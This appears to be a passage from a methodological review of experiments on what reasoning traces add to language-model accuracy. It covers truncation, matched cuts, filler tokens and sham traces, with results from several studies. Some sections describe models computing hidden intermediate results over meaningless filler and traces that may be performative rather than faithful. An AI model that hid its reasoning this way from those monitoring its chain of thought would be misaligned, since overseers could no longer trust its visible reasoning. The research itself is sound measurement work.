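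It never happened after the model ended its trace naturally. The table includes those natural endings, so it understates how often a forced end failed. Among the QwQ-32B traces that DEER cut short, the rate was 45.6%. The rate also depended on how much of the trace was removed. For R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, it was low when DEER removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40% when it removed more than nine tenths.

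The text before the second token looks like the missing reasoning. It was longer when the cut had removed more (correlation 0.67 across 168 responses), and it contained nearly all the occurrences of "Wait".

This continued reasoning also raised accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed this by strengthening R1-Distill-14B's attention to the inserted token (the weight the model gave it when writing later tokens). Among the 99 MATH-500 responses that had resumed reasoning, this cut resumption to 19% and lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%. Accuracy rose slightly in the other 401 responses, so the intervention itself probably did not cause the loss. Without the intervention, an experimenter using a truncation curve would have attributed those 12 percentage points to the part of the trace they kept.

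Counting second end tokens can miss a lot of reasoning. When Koh and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B an empty thinking block, it never wrote a second end token, but its responses averaged 2,903 tokens, compared with 822 after a full trace. QwQ-32B averaged 4,794 tokens after an empty block, only 13% fewer than in its whole normal response.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Residual reasoning and distribution shift also affect truncation curves. If the model resumes reasoning after the cut, the removed part of the trace looks less useful than it was. A closing marker in the middle of an argument, where the model would not have put one, can make the removed part look more useful than it was, because the unfamiliar input can itself lower accuracy.

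Boppana and colleagues found signs of this in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. As a trace went on, probes became better at reading the final answer from the model's internal activity, but forced answers barely improved in accuracy until late in the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the forcing prompt may be the cause, because the model did not write it. But a probe may also detect an answer before the model can use it, so the gap between probe accuracy and forced-answer accuracy does not directly measure the shift cost.

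Wu and colleagues saw lower accuracy when they forced a bare answer. This might be because the forced format reduced resumed reasoning, or because it increased the accuracy lost to distribution shift.

A better-prepared ending can reduce both errors. Models often state a boxed answer just before they close a thinking block, and a cut usually removes that signal. Koh and colleagues tried several endings on the same traces from R1-Distill-14B, all cut by DEER:

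| Ending | Accuracy | Second end token | Tokens after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| End token only | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| Phrase announcing the answer, then end token | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| End token, then the opening of a boxed answer | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| End token only, second one forbidden | 69.4% | 0% | 2,189 |

The announcing phrase nearly eliminated resumption without lowering accuracy. Forbidding the second token removed the sign of resumed reasoning, but the model then wrote longer, less accurate responses. But DEER cuts the trace only where the model is already confident, so these endings might reduce accuracy more at an arbitrary point.

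### Matched cuts

Instead of trying to make a cut harmless, an experimenter can compare two cuts that do similar harm. Let A(s) be the accuracy that the first s steps would support without either error. The earlier equation for a control run then becomes

measured accuracy at s = A(s) − shift cost + residual reasoning.

If a second cut at step s′ in the same trace has about the same shift cost and residual reasoning, subtracting one measurement from the other leaves A(s) − A(s′). This should work best when the cuts are close together. Models resume reasoning more often when a cut removes more of the trace, so a cut near the start and one near the end will have different errors.

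Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used this design to test whether steps written after a model has settled on an answer still matter. They estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal activity, and looked for steps that hardly changed it. In each trace they made three cuts: one at a chosen step S, one at a neighbouring step one or two places away, and one at a step R picked at random. After each cut they forced an answer. The two comparisons for a trace are

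difference from neighbour = correct(S) − correct(S + δ), with δ = −2, −1, 1 or 2

difference from random = correct(S) − correct(R),

where correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because each difference comes from a single trace, the difficulty of the question cancels out.

Over 2,088 traces from eight models, cutting at the chosen step gave 2.8 points higher accuracy than cutting at a neighbouring step (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.7) and 7.8 points higher than cutting at a random step. Li and colleagues stress the larger figure, but it is harder to interpret because a random cut often falls much earlier in the trace, before the model has done the necessary work. Part of the 7.8 points therefore reflects the position of the cut.

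The average also covers very different results for different tasks.

| Questions | Traces | Chosen cut minus neighbouring cut, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting objects in order from clues | 400 | +8.0 | 2.5 to 13.5 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 325 | +7.7 | 2.8 to 12.9 |
| ProsQA (planning) | 39 | +10.3 | 2.6 to 20.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 400 | +4.5 | 1.8 to 7.5 |
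| MATH-500 | 363 | −0.3 | −4.4 to 4.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 161 | −0.6 | −4.3 to 3.1 |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 400 | −4.5 | −9.8 to 0.8 |

Li and colleagues take the positive results as evidence that the text after the chosen step is padding on simpler tasks. The way they chose the step weakens this conclusion. From each trace, they took the candidate step where the probability of the correct answer was highest, so a forced answer is more likely to be correct there than at a neighboring step, even if neither step does anything useful.

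A second experiment avoids the abrupt end but has the same selection problem. Li and colleagues kept the whole trace and replaced one step with text of the same length from another trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points when they replaced the chosen step, 2.0 when they replaced a neighbour and 2.1 when they replaced a random step.

Matched cuts just before and just after a step can also measure what that step contributes. Li and colleagues did this in 73 traces with a sudden jump in the internal probability. Compared with neighbouring cuts, accuracy was 2.7 points lower just before the jump and 13.7 points higher just after it. They interpret this as a sign that the model no longer needed the text after the jump. The results also suggest that the step containing the jump was important, since keeping it raised accuracy considerably.

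A new study can avoid the selection problem by choosing the step with a rule that ignores the correct answer, such as the first sentence that checks an earlier result. The experimenter then cuts the trace just before and just after that sentence, makes the same pair of cuts around a nearby sentence of another kind, and adds the same ending to all four shortened traces. Recording the length of every response shows whether the model resumed reasoning by about the same amount after each cut. If it didn't, subtracting the results of one cut from those of another doesn't remove the effect of the resumed reasoning. Sentences that state the final answer need a separate analysis.

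## Replacing the trace with meaningless tokens

Cutting a trace short removes token positions along with the reasoning, so truncation can't separate their effects. Filler tokens seem to solve this problem. If an experimenter replaces a 200-token trace with 200 dots, the model has the same number of positions before its answer, but the dots contain no useful information. Y(own) − Y(filler) should then give the effect of the content, and Y(filler) − Y(none) the effect of the extra positions.

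Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, count any string as filler if it takes little computation and comes before a token that takes more, so dots, Latin dummy text and a repetition of the question would all qualify. They found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks, which agrees with the null result of Lanham and colleagues (2023). Some newer models do gain from filler, and a few get much worse, so it is not always inert.

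### What extra positions can and cannot add

A language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. At every layer, a position can use the outputs of earlier positions from the layer below. Each layer processes the positions in parallel, so a model can spread a calculation over several of them.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a forum post, uses the greatest common divisor to illustrate how a model could use filler tokens. The usual method is a chain of divisions, each of which needs the remainder from the one before. For 84 and 36, dividing 84 by 36 leaves 12, and dividing 36 by 12 leaves 0, so the answer is 12. With 36 filler positions, a model could instead test every candidate from 1 to 36 in parallel, one at each position. A later layer would then pick the largest candidate that divides both numbers.

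Filler can't lengthen the chain of steps. A result from the last layer has nowhere to go unless the model writes it down as a token, which then enters the first layer at the next position. A dot that the experimenter has fixed in advance carries no such result. For a model with L layers, the limits are roughly

longest chain with any amount of filler = L

longest chain with a written trace of k tokens = (k + 1) × L.

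A 60-layer model that writes ten tokens before its answer could take up to 660 steps in sequence. If those tokens are replaced with dots, it could take only 60, however many dots there are. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on how many steps in sequence a particular model can take without writing any of them down.

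For example, a model asked when Barack Obama's wife was born has to identify Michelle Obama before it can recall her date of birth. Without a trace, the layers that identify her have to come before the layers that recall the date. If the model writes her name first, it can look up the date starting again from the first layer. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, another forum post, compares filler to wider layers and a written trace to additional layers.

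A reply to that post explains how filler could help even on a problem that looks sequential. Suppose a model can't complete some step within three layers at a single position, but can if it splits the work among several positions. Filler then saves layers for the steps that follow. An experimenter therefore can't predict from the type of problem alone whether filler will help.

### Counting to 300

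Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested 17 models with filler on two sets of problems. One set contained 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests. The other contained generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Each prompt began with ten solved examples and told the model to answer immediately with just a number. The problem was followed by a line that began "Filler: 1 2 3" and counted up to 300 for the competition problems and 100 for the arithmetic. Greenblatt forced the answer by prefilling "Answer:" where the model allowed it, and otherwise put that word at the end of the user's message.

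| Model | Competition problems, no filler → filler | Arithmetic, no filler → filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% → 51.0% | 46.8% → 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% → 53.3% | 53.2% → 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% → 29.1% | 25.0% → 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2% → 30.4% | 16.7% → 18.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6% → 32.7% | 16.2% → 15.0% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% → 16.9% | 10.5% → 10.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% → 10.6% | 6.7% → 6.7% |

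Opus 4.5's gain on the competition problems is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷). The choice of filler hardly mattered for this model, which scored 50% with repeated ellipses and 51% with 300 words of Latin dummy text.

Opus 4.5 also solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could reason for up to 12,000 tokens. Reasoning therefore adds about 45 points in total, of which the counting filler recovers 6, which would leave 39 or 40 for the content of the trace. Extra positions seem to explain a small part of what this model gains from reasoning, although the split is approximate because 300 numbers take up far fewer positions than a long trace can.

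Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 7 points on the competition problems but lowered it by 21 points on arithmetic. Repeating the arithmetic problem ten times, which also makes the prompt longer, raised its accuracy to 68.3%. The drop therefore seems to come from something about the counting sequence, perhaps because the model confused the counting numbers with those in the problem. An experimenter who had tried only counting on arithmetic would have concluded that extra positions hurt this model.

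Repeating the problem often worked as well as filler and sometimes better. Opus 4.5 scored 51.2% with five copies of a competition problem. Qwen3-235B improved from 31.6% to 35.8% with repetition, but its gain from filler was within the range of chance. Repetition does more than add positions, though. Each position in a language model can only use information from the text up to that point, so a second copy lets the model process the early words of the problem using information from the later ones. The difference between repetition and meaningless filler may partly measure this benefit.

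### Telling the model about the filler

Greenblatt's prompt explained that the numbers would give the model extra space to process the problem. A reader of the post asked whether this sentence, rather than the extra space, had raised accuracy. Models are sensitive to details of their prompts, and the sentence might have signalled that a correct answer was expected. In reply, Greenblatt ran Opus 4.5 without the explanation, with the numbers described as "distractor tokens", and with the explanation but no numbers.

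A balanced placebo design varies what people are told separately from what they get. The original runs with and without filler form such a design when combined with the run without the explanation and the run without the numbers.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 45.8% |
| Counting to 300 | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The filler added 5.2 points without the explanation and 5.3 with it, while the explanation added 0.6 or 0.7. The two effects add up here, whereas belief halved the drug's effect in the invented pain scores earlier. Calling the numbers distractors made no difference either, with a score of 51.1%. Greenblatt's significance test implies a standard error of about 1.1 points for the effect of the filler, so the explanation could still have an effect of a point or two, but it can't account for most of the gain.

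The parallel with a drug trial is imperfect. The line of numbers was still labelled "Filler" after Greenblatt removed the explanation, which gave the model some indication of what the numbers were. The model's input also shows whether the promised numbers are there, whereas a patient can't tell whether a capsule contains the drug. Another reader suggested telling the model in every run that filler will follow with a certain probability. The wording is then true and identical in both conditions, and only the presence of the filler differs.

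### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, ran a broader test with 13 models, 17 kinds of filler and 1,000 problems per task. The filler included counting, Fibonacci numbers, lists of animals and US states, and the word "pause" repeated. They put the same filler in the solved examples and at the start of the model's output, where a trace would be. The largest gain they report from filler is 13 points, excluding one model whose result they treat as unreliable.

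The table shows some of their results with ten examples and counting from 1 to 100. The arithmetic is similar to Greenblatt's, and the multiplication is of two four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic without filler | Change with filler | Multiplication without filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
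| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

The 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic is unreliable. This model doesn't accept prefills, so Baherwani and colleagues had to ask it to write the numbers itself, and in about 90% of its responses it also wrote out some reasoning. They discarded those responses, which probably left the easier problems. The method can change scores substantially, since Opus 4.5 scored 67% with it and 57–58% when they prefilled the start of the answer to prevent any reasoning.

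The best kind of filler depended on the number of examples in the prompt. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, random numbers and the digits of pi were among the most harmful fillers with no examples and among the most helpful with ten. Several other fillers raised accuracy without examples but lowered it with them. At one of the lengths tested, 13 of the 17 fillers lowered accuracy with no examples, and all 17 raised it with ten.

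The examples probably improve results overall by making the filler familiar. A model that has just seen ten answers follow ten rows of random digits has been shown that an answer comes after such a row. At a length of 100 tokens, the standard deviation of the change across the 17 fillers fell from 5.2 points with no examples to 1.2 with ten. Familiarity doesn't explain why the ranking of the fillers reverses, however. With only 1,000 problems, differences of about a point between fillers are hard to distinguish from chance, so the ranking without examples is more reliable than the ranking with ten.

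### Broken answers

Some fillers made Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy collapse. With ten examples and no filler, the model solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems. Lists of animals, fruits or NATO alphabet words reduced this to zero, and repeating "pause" lowered it by 79 points. Fibonacci numbers and ellipses raised it by about 1.5 points. Baherwani and colleagues found that when accuracy collapsed, the model also broke the answer format, writing very long outputs instead of short answers. This happened even when only a quarter of the filler tokens were animal names.

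A 90-point loss caused by broken formatting doesn't measure how much a trace contributes, but a common way of scoring filler experiments would treat it as a strong result. *CASE* (2026) replaces each trace with ellipses and counts the share of 500 answers that change, treating a higher share as stronger reliance on the trace. If the filler breaks the format, nearly every answer changes, and the model would appear to rely almost completely on its trace. Scoring accuracy instead doesn't remove the problem, but an experimenter who also counts malformed answers will notice it.

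### A gain without access to the question

Even a clear gain from filler does not prove that the model used the filler positions to work on the problem. Baherwani and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-235B by blocking attention, which lets one position read from others. On multiplication with no examples, the model scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. When they stopped the filler positions from reading anything before them, including the question, the model still scored 60.7%.

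Positions that have no access to the question can't compute anything about it, so the 3.6-point gain must have another source, such as a change in how the model distributes its attention when it answers, or the greater distance between the question and the answer. In separate runs with ten examples and random numbers as the filler, blocking access to only the question didn't remove the gain either. The model scored 67.0% when the filler had access to the question, 67.5% when it didn't, and 63.9% with no filler.

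These gains are small and come from one model. Opus 4.5 gains more and shows a different pattern. Baherwani and colleagues repeated the word "pause" either before or after the multiplication problem. Accuracy was 71.8% with no filler, 73.4% with the filler before the problem and 80.7% with the filler after it. Positions before the problem can't carry information about it, so we would expect this result if Opus 4.5 used the later positions for the calculation. Outside researchers can't test this directly because they don't have access to the model's internal activity.

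### What two models compute over the dots

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested this directly in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They gave the models five solved examples with filler and used questions with a known intermediate value. One question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). Other questions define several variables in terms of each other and ask for a value that depends on one of them.

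Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the equations from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's accuracy on an easier version from 18% to 36%. It also raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% when the model had to add a number to a single recalled fact. Greenblatt had found hardly any gain for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic expressions, so a null result on one task is weak evidence that filler won't help the same model on another.

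To see what happened at the dots, Brauer and colleagues converted the model's internal state at each position into the tokens it most resembled, a method called the logit lens. For questions like the one about tungsten, the first atomic number appeared at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers usually still appeared but the sum was missing.

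A value can be present without affecting the answer, so they also transplanted internal states between questions. They took two questions that added the same number to different facts, and replaced what later positions could read from the dots in one question with the corresponding states from the other. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. For questions with two atomic numbers, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53.

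This is good evidence that the dots held intermediate results and that the model used them. The evidence covers only problems chosen because their intermediate results are easy to name, and the modest share of complete swaps suggests that much of the information reached the answer by other routes. The location of the intermediate values is also consistent with the limit on sequential steps. On the equations, the values appeared in the same layer order as when the model answered without filler, but were spread over more positions. With a written trace, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

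Brauer and colleagues found that scrambling the order of the numbers or letters lowered DeepSeek V3's score on the single-fact questions by about 10 points, which gives a rough estimate of the harm that filler can do. The number of positions was about the same, so the loss must come from the scrambled order. An experimenter who had tried only the scrambled version would have found a gain of about 8 points instead of 18.

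### Repeating and non-repeating filler

Long runs of a repeated symbol may also make measurements less reliable. In their comparison of faithfulness measures, Zaman and Srivastava replaced every character of a trace with three dots. In their later study of hints, they replaced the whole trace with a single set of three dots because they had found that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements.

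The finding makes sense if a long run of dots itself disturbs the model. Three dots in place of a paragraph look like an ordinary omission, while hundreds in a row are rare in normal text. But the shorter filler no longer preserves the token positions, which is what made filler attractive. A single set of dots is close to an answer-only condition, so it measures roughly the total effect of reasoning and can't show what the content adds at equal length. "More reliable" also referred to detecting whether a trace is faithful, not to measuring accuracy.

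Counting avoids part of this conflict because it doesn't repeat, is common in ordinary text, and can be as long as the experimenter likes.

### Interpreting a result of no gain

The change in accuracy that filler produces combines a possible benefit with a possible harm:

Y(filler) − Y(none) = benefit of extra positions − shift cost of the filler.

A result of zero may mean no benefit, or a benefit offset by an equal harm. Brauer and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. On sums of two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3's net gain was only about 3 points, but counting turned 135 of 1,500 answers from wrong to right, so dozens of others must have gone from right to wrong.

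Additional runs can show which reading is more likely.

| Additional finding | Meaning of "no gain" |
|---|---|
| The same filler clearly helps this model on another task | Extra positions probably don't help on these questions |
| Several kinds of filler make no difference at any length, with examples in the prompt | Extra positions probably don't help |
| A short filler helps and a longer one doesn't | The longer filler does harm that cancels a real benefit |
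| More answers are malformed or very long | The filler did harm |
| Accuracy also falls on questions the model normally finds easy | The filler did harm |
| Accuracy without filler is near 0% or 100% | The questions can't show an effect |

A task on which filler is known to help can serve as a positive control. If filler helps on the equations from Brauer and colleagues but not on the experimenter's own questions, the filler and the prompt evidently work, so the null result is good evidence that filler doesn't help on those questions.

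Another control places the same filler before the question, which adds the same strange text but gives the model no extra positions in which to process the problem. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 scored 52.5% with filler after the problem and 44.2% with filler before it. This 8.3-point difference is larger than the 6.7-point gain over the run with no filler. It is also a better estimate of the benefit of the extra positions if filler is equally disruptive in both places, but that is doubtful because text just before the answer may be more disruptive.

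By these standards, Lanham and colleagues' null result was ambiguous when they published it in 2023, because they gave the model no examples of filler and had no task on which filler was known to help. Greenblatt's results make the simple interpretation more credible for models of that period, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from filler even with ten examples and at a length that helped other models. For a current model, a null result from a single row of dots with no examples would be weak evidence.

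### Choosing the type, length and examples

**Type.** Counting is a sensible default, with ellipses as a second filler of a different kind. The second filler matters more for problems with many numbers, as Gemini 3 Pro's loss on arithmetic shows. Scrambled sequences, lists of unrelated words and special tokens are riskier. An experimenter who tries many fillers should choose one on a separate set of questions, because the best of 17 fillers will look better than it is. They should also report the results for the others.

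Matching the length of the filler to the length of the trace works only for short traces. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) added between 16 and 8,192 filler tokens to multiple-choice questions for models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Once the filler exceeded 1,024 tokens, accuracy fell in almost all cases to between 20% and 30%, about what guessing among four options would give. Padding tokens, which developers use to make inputs equal in length, severely hurt performance in most models once there were more than 64 of them. These tests used no examples. Greenblatt's tests did, and Opus 4.5 still scored 50.2% on the competition problems after counting to 3,000.

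Reasoning models often write traces of several thousand tokens, and filler that long could hurt performance more than its extra positions help. It is better to try several lengths, such as 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 tokens, and report the results for all of them. The best result estimates what extra positions can add, and a run at the full length of the trace gives the comparison at equal length, if the answers remain readable. Lengths should be counted in tokens with the model's own tokenizer, because counting from 1 to 100 takes about 200 tokens, and a tokenizer may merge a long row of dots into a few.

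**Placement.** The filler belongs between the question and the word that introduces the answer. When Jang and colleagues put it after "Answer:", accuracy dropped sharply, probably because the model tended to continue the filler. To stand in for a trace, the filler should also be in the model's output. Greenblatt put it in the user's message, as did Brauer and colleagues in most of their tests. Their results measure the effect of adding extra positions, but not exactly the effect of replacing a trace with filler. If a model doesn't support prefills, an experimenter can also ask it to write the filler itself, but it may write some reasoning as well.

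Including about ten solved examples in the prompt, with the same filler in the same place, shows the model the format and makes broken answers less likely. The run without filler needs the same examples with the filler removed, and the normal run needs them with reasoning traces. Otherwise the comparison also includes the effect of the examples, which can be large. Without filler, Qwen3.5-397B solved none of the multiplication problems when given no examples and 90.6% when given ten.

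## Replacing the trace with fluent text that does not solve the problem

Dots and counting can match the length of a reasoning trace, but they don't read like one. A closer imitation is text that has the length, tone and format of reasoning but does nothing to solve the problem, comparable to an active placebo in a drug trial. With this text as the sham, Y(own) − Y(sham) should measure what the content of the trace adds. The comparison fails if the text misleads the model, or if the model works out the problem without using the text.

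### Three kinds of text

Suppose a question asks for the two-digit number that becomes 12 less than nine times its own value when someone writes a 5 in front of it. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. An experimenter could replace the trace with any of these texts:

| Kind of text | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking phrases with no information | "Let me go through this slowly. Yes, that works. So this must be the answer." | It announces an answer without giving one |
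| A true but irrelevant passage | A paragraph on how the US Constitution limited the federal government's power to end slavery | It doesn't look like reasoning, so the model may discard it and start again |
| A sound trace for a different problem | Correct working for the price of three notebooks | The model may answer the other problem |

A scrambled trace still contains much of the useful content of the original. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, put finished traces into a model's context and asked for the answer. In one of their eight setups, accuracy on difficult multiple-choice exam questions was 49.9% without the trace, 84.2% with it, and 69.6% with all its words in random order. Wikipedia passages of similar topic and length produced almost no gain. This makes them a much better control than the shuffled words, although a small benefit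 from relevant facts could have offset a small harm in that result.

### When the model follows the text

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put four kinds of text at the start of a model's thinking block:

- **Uninformative:** one of 15 short texts that the researchers put together from common thinking phrases.
- **Irrelevant:** a trace for a completely different question, such as one about photosynthesis in place of algebra.
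- **Misdirecting:** a trace for a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) for one polynomial when the real question asks for p(8) of another.
- **Incorrect:** a trace for the right question that reaches a wrong answer.

Only the uninformative and irrelevant texts can serve as shams, because the others do bear on the question.

The main tests used five DeepSeek R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and 2,064 questions from five sets in mathematics, science and programming. Without inserted text, every model averaged above 70%. All four kinds of text lowered accuracy, and irrelevant traces were among the most harmful. In the worst combination of model and text, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value, to 8% at most. A model that guessed on the two multiple-choice sets and got everything else wrong would still average about 10% over the five sets. A lack of reasoning can't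 explain a score below that, so the inserted text must have led the model to wrong or unusable answers.

Larger models did not handle irrelevant traces better. When the researchers inserted only the first 10% of an irrelevant trace, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The pattern was similar in two other model families, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep. Yet the large models were almost always right when asked directly whether an irrelevant trace addressed the question. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a sham trace is harmless just because the model can identify it as irrelevant.

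Yang and colleagues also read 30 correct and 30 incorrect responses that the 70-billion-parameter model produced after a short irrelevant opening was inserted. In 28 of the incorrect responses, the model continued in the style of the inserted text. In 16 of the correct responses, the model identified the mismatch during thinking, in 9 it solved the problem after the thinking block, and in the other 5 it guessed correctly.

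These accuracies don't estimate Y(sham). The researchers wanted to measure recovery, so they left the thinking block open and let the model keep reasoning. Nearly all the failures they read came from following the text, and most of the successes came from new reasoning. Neither shows how well the model answers without useful reasoning.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* seems to contradict these results. It replaced one step of a model's trace with a Wikipedia paragraph or the opening of an unrelated trace, and the models usually still reached the right answer. But the model's earlier steps stayed in place, and the test included only problems that all the models had already solved. Unrelated openings could still mislead models early in a trace. When the researchers added "Wait" after an opening inserted a tenth of the way through, the share of logic problems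 that models solved in most attempts rose by 20.5 points. A sham that replaces the whole trace leaves no earlier steps to return to, so it is probably more likely to mislead models.

### Swapped solutions to arithmetic problems

*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) came closer to the comparison a sham control requires. Qwen3-8B answered GSM8K problems after being given a finished solution, which was sometimes the benchmark's solution to a different problem.

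| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.1% |
| The model's own trace | 89.2% |
| The benchmark's solution to the same problem | 94.9% |
| The benchmark's solution to another problem | 43.4% |

The total effect of the model's own trace, measured against no text, is 39.0 points. Against the swapped solution, the trace appears to add 45.8 points, because the swapped solution scored 6.8 points below no text. The model may have lost some of those 6.8 points by copying the swapped solution's answer, since GSM8K solutions normally end with an answer line, and similar lines overrode correct working in Garcia's tests.

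Yamaguchi takes the 43.4% as a sign that the model often ignores its reasoning and relies on shortcuts from the question. A simpler explanation is that the model can solve 50.1% of the problems unaided, so it will still solve many of them after reading something useless. The result doesn't show that the model ignores a helpful trace.

The comparison also mixes two sources of text. The swapped solutions come from the benchmark, so they are best compared with the benchmark's solution to the right problem. The difference is 51.6 points. To measure what the model's own trace adds, an experimenter should swap the model's traces between problems.

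### Filler that looks neutral on average

In the image-generation experiment by Xu and colleagues, pictures scored 0.88 out of 2 without a plan, 0.83 with fluent filler and 1.27 with the system's own plan. To make the filler, the researchers wrote eight general remarks about photography, such as one about soft and even lighting, and combined them to match the word count of the system's plan. None of the remarks mentioned an object, colour, number or position.

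The filler's average effect was −0.05, with a standard error of 0.04, and two human annotators found no loss on a separate set of 40 prompts. This suggests that the filler is nearly neutral on average, but its effect differs between easy and hard prompts. To limit regression to the mean, the researchers grouped the prompts by how well the system did without a plan in one run, then measured the filler's effect in another.

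| Score without a plan, first run | Prompts | Effect of filler, second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (failure) | 89 | +0.04 |
| 1 (partial success) | 51 | −0.27 |
| 2 (success) | 60 | −0.15 |

The system already failed almost half of the prompts in the sample, so the filler could hardly lower scores on those. It lowered scores somewhat on the rest. The same filler also lowered scores by 0.10 and 0.15 on two other image generators.

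### When unrelated text helps

Unrelated text can also raise scores. Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026), in *Right Tool, Right Job*, trained a small model on French and tested it on three sets of English questions. They placed French–English word pairs before each question, hoping the translations would help. Relevant pairs raised average accuracy by 2.33 points, but random pairs raised it by 2.60. Even pairing English words with themselves raised it by 1.60.

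Without the unrelated list, the researchers might have credited the translations with the gain. They had first seen gains of 5 to 9 points, partly because they had used an English answer format without the list and a French one with it. But the experiment gives little evidence about why unrelated text helps. Average accuracy was only 43.8% without a list, and the model scored close to chance on every set of questions, so a slight shift in which answer it favoured could have produced the whole gain. The lists were also vocabulary aids rather than reasoning traces.

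In other tasks, text meant to contribute nothing may itself raise the score. *Reasoning or Rambling? (2025)* replaced the thinking that one AI agent presented when trying to persuade another. The persuasion rate was 65.8% with the original reasoning, 62.3% with padding tokens of equal length, and 70.9% with the conclusion repeated to the same length. Repeating a conclusion adds no argument but can still persuade, so it isn't an inert control for persuasion.

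### Detecting misdirection and new reasoning

If a borrowed trace misleads the model, some of its answers should match the answer to the borrowed problem. A few will match by chance, which the experimenter can estimate from a trace that the model didn't see:

copying rate = share matching the borrowed trace's answer − share matching an unseen trace's answer.

Suppose 30 of 200 answers match the answer in the borrowed trace, and 4 match the answer in a trace the model did not see. The copying rate is then (30 − 4)/200, or 13%. If the model would have answered half of the copied questions correctly without any text, copying lowered its accuracy by about 6.5 points. This check still works after the experimenter deletes the borrowed answer from the text, because the model may finish the borrowed calculation and give the same answer.

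Signs of new reasoning after the sham are a long response, numbers or names from the real question, and expressions of doubt. After the paragraph about slavery, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to its two-digit number. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, a classifier labelled 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed traces as expressing doubt. The share rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences, so the first few sentences after the sham are the ones to check.

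The models did more new reasoning after a Wikipedia paragraph than after the opening of an unrelated trace. QwQ-32B's traces became 167% longer after the paragraph and 35% longer after the borrowed opening. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the increases were 54% and 22%. Encyclopaedic text seems more likely to make a model start again, and a borrowed trace more likely to draw it into the wrong problem. The Wikipedia paragraph could therefore give a lower bound on the effect of content if it doesn't mislead the model, and the borrowed trace could give an upper bound if it doesn't prompt new reasoning.

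Closing the thinking block and writing the opening words of the answer leaves the model little opportunity for new reasoning, but doesn't stop it from copying.

### Why no text is neutral for every task

Whether a filler text is neutral depends on the model, the task and the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that all 17 of their fillers helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. Lists of animals, which had ruined another Qwen model's answers on multiplication, were among the more helpful fillers for counting variables.

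The effect of fluent text probably also depends on the text, the model and the questions. A history passage full of dates may interfere with arithmetic but do no harm in a grammar test. Thinking phrases such as "I'm sure this is right" may make a model commit to its first guess, which would matter more on questions where that guess is often wrong. An experimenter therefore has to test each text with the study's model and questions.

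### Writing, matching and piloting the text

1. **Prepare two kinds of text.** Traces that the same model wrote for other questions and passages on an unrelated subject are a good pair, because they tend to fail in opposite ways. Thinking phrases suit short traces. The texts that Yang and colleagues wrote are all under about 100 words, and repeating one until it fills several thousand tokens would make it strange in a new way.

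2. **Remove useful content and stated answers.** Search each text for the correct answer and for distinctive terms from the question. Delete the line that states the borrowed answer, but keep a record of it for the copying check. Add a run in which the model's own trace also lacks its answer line, since otherwise the comparison includes the value of having the answer stated.

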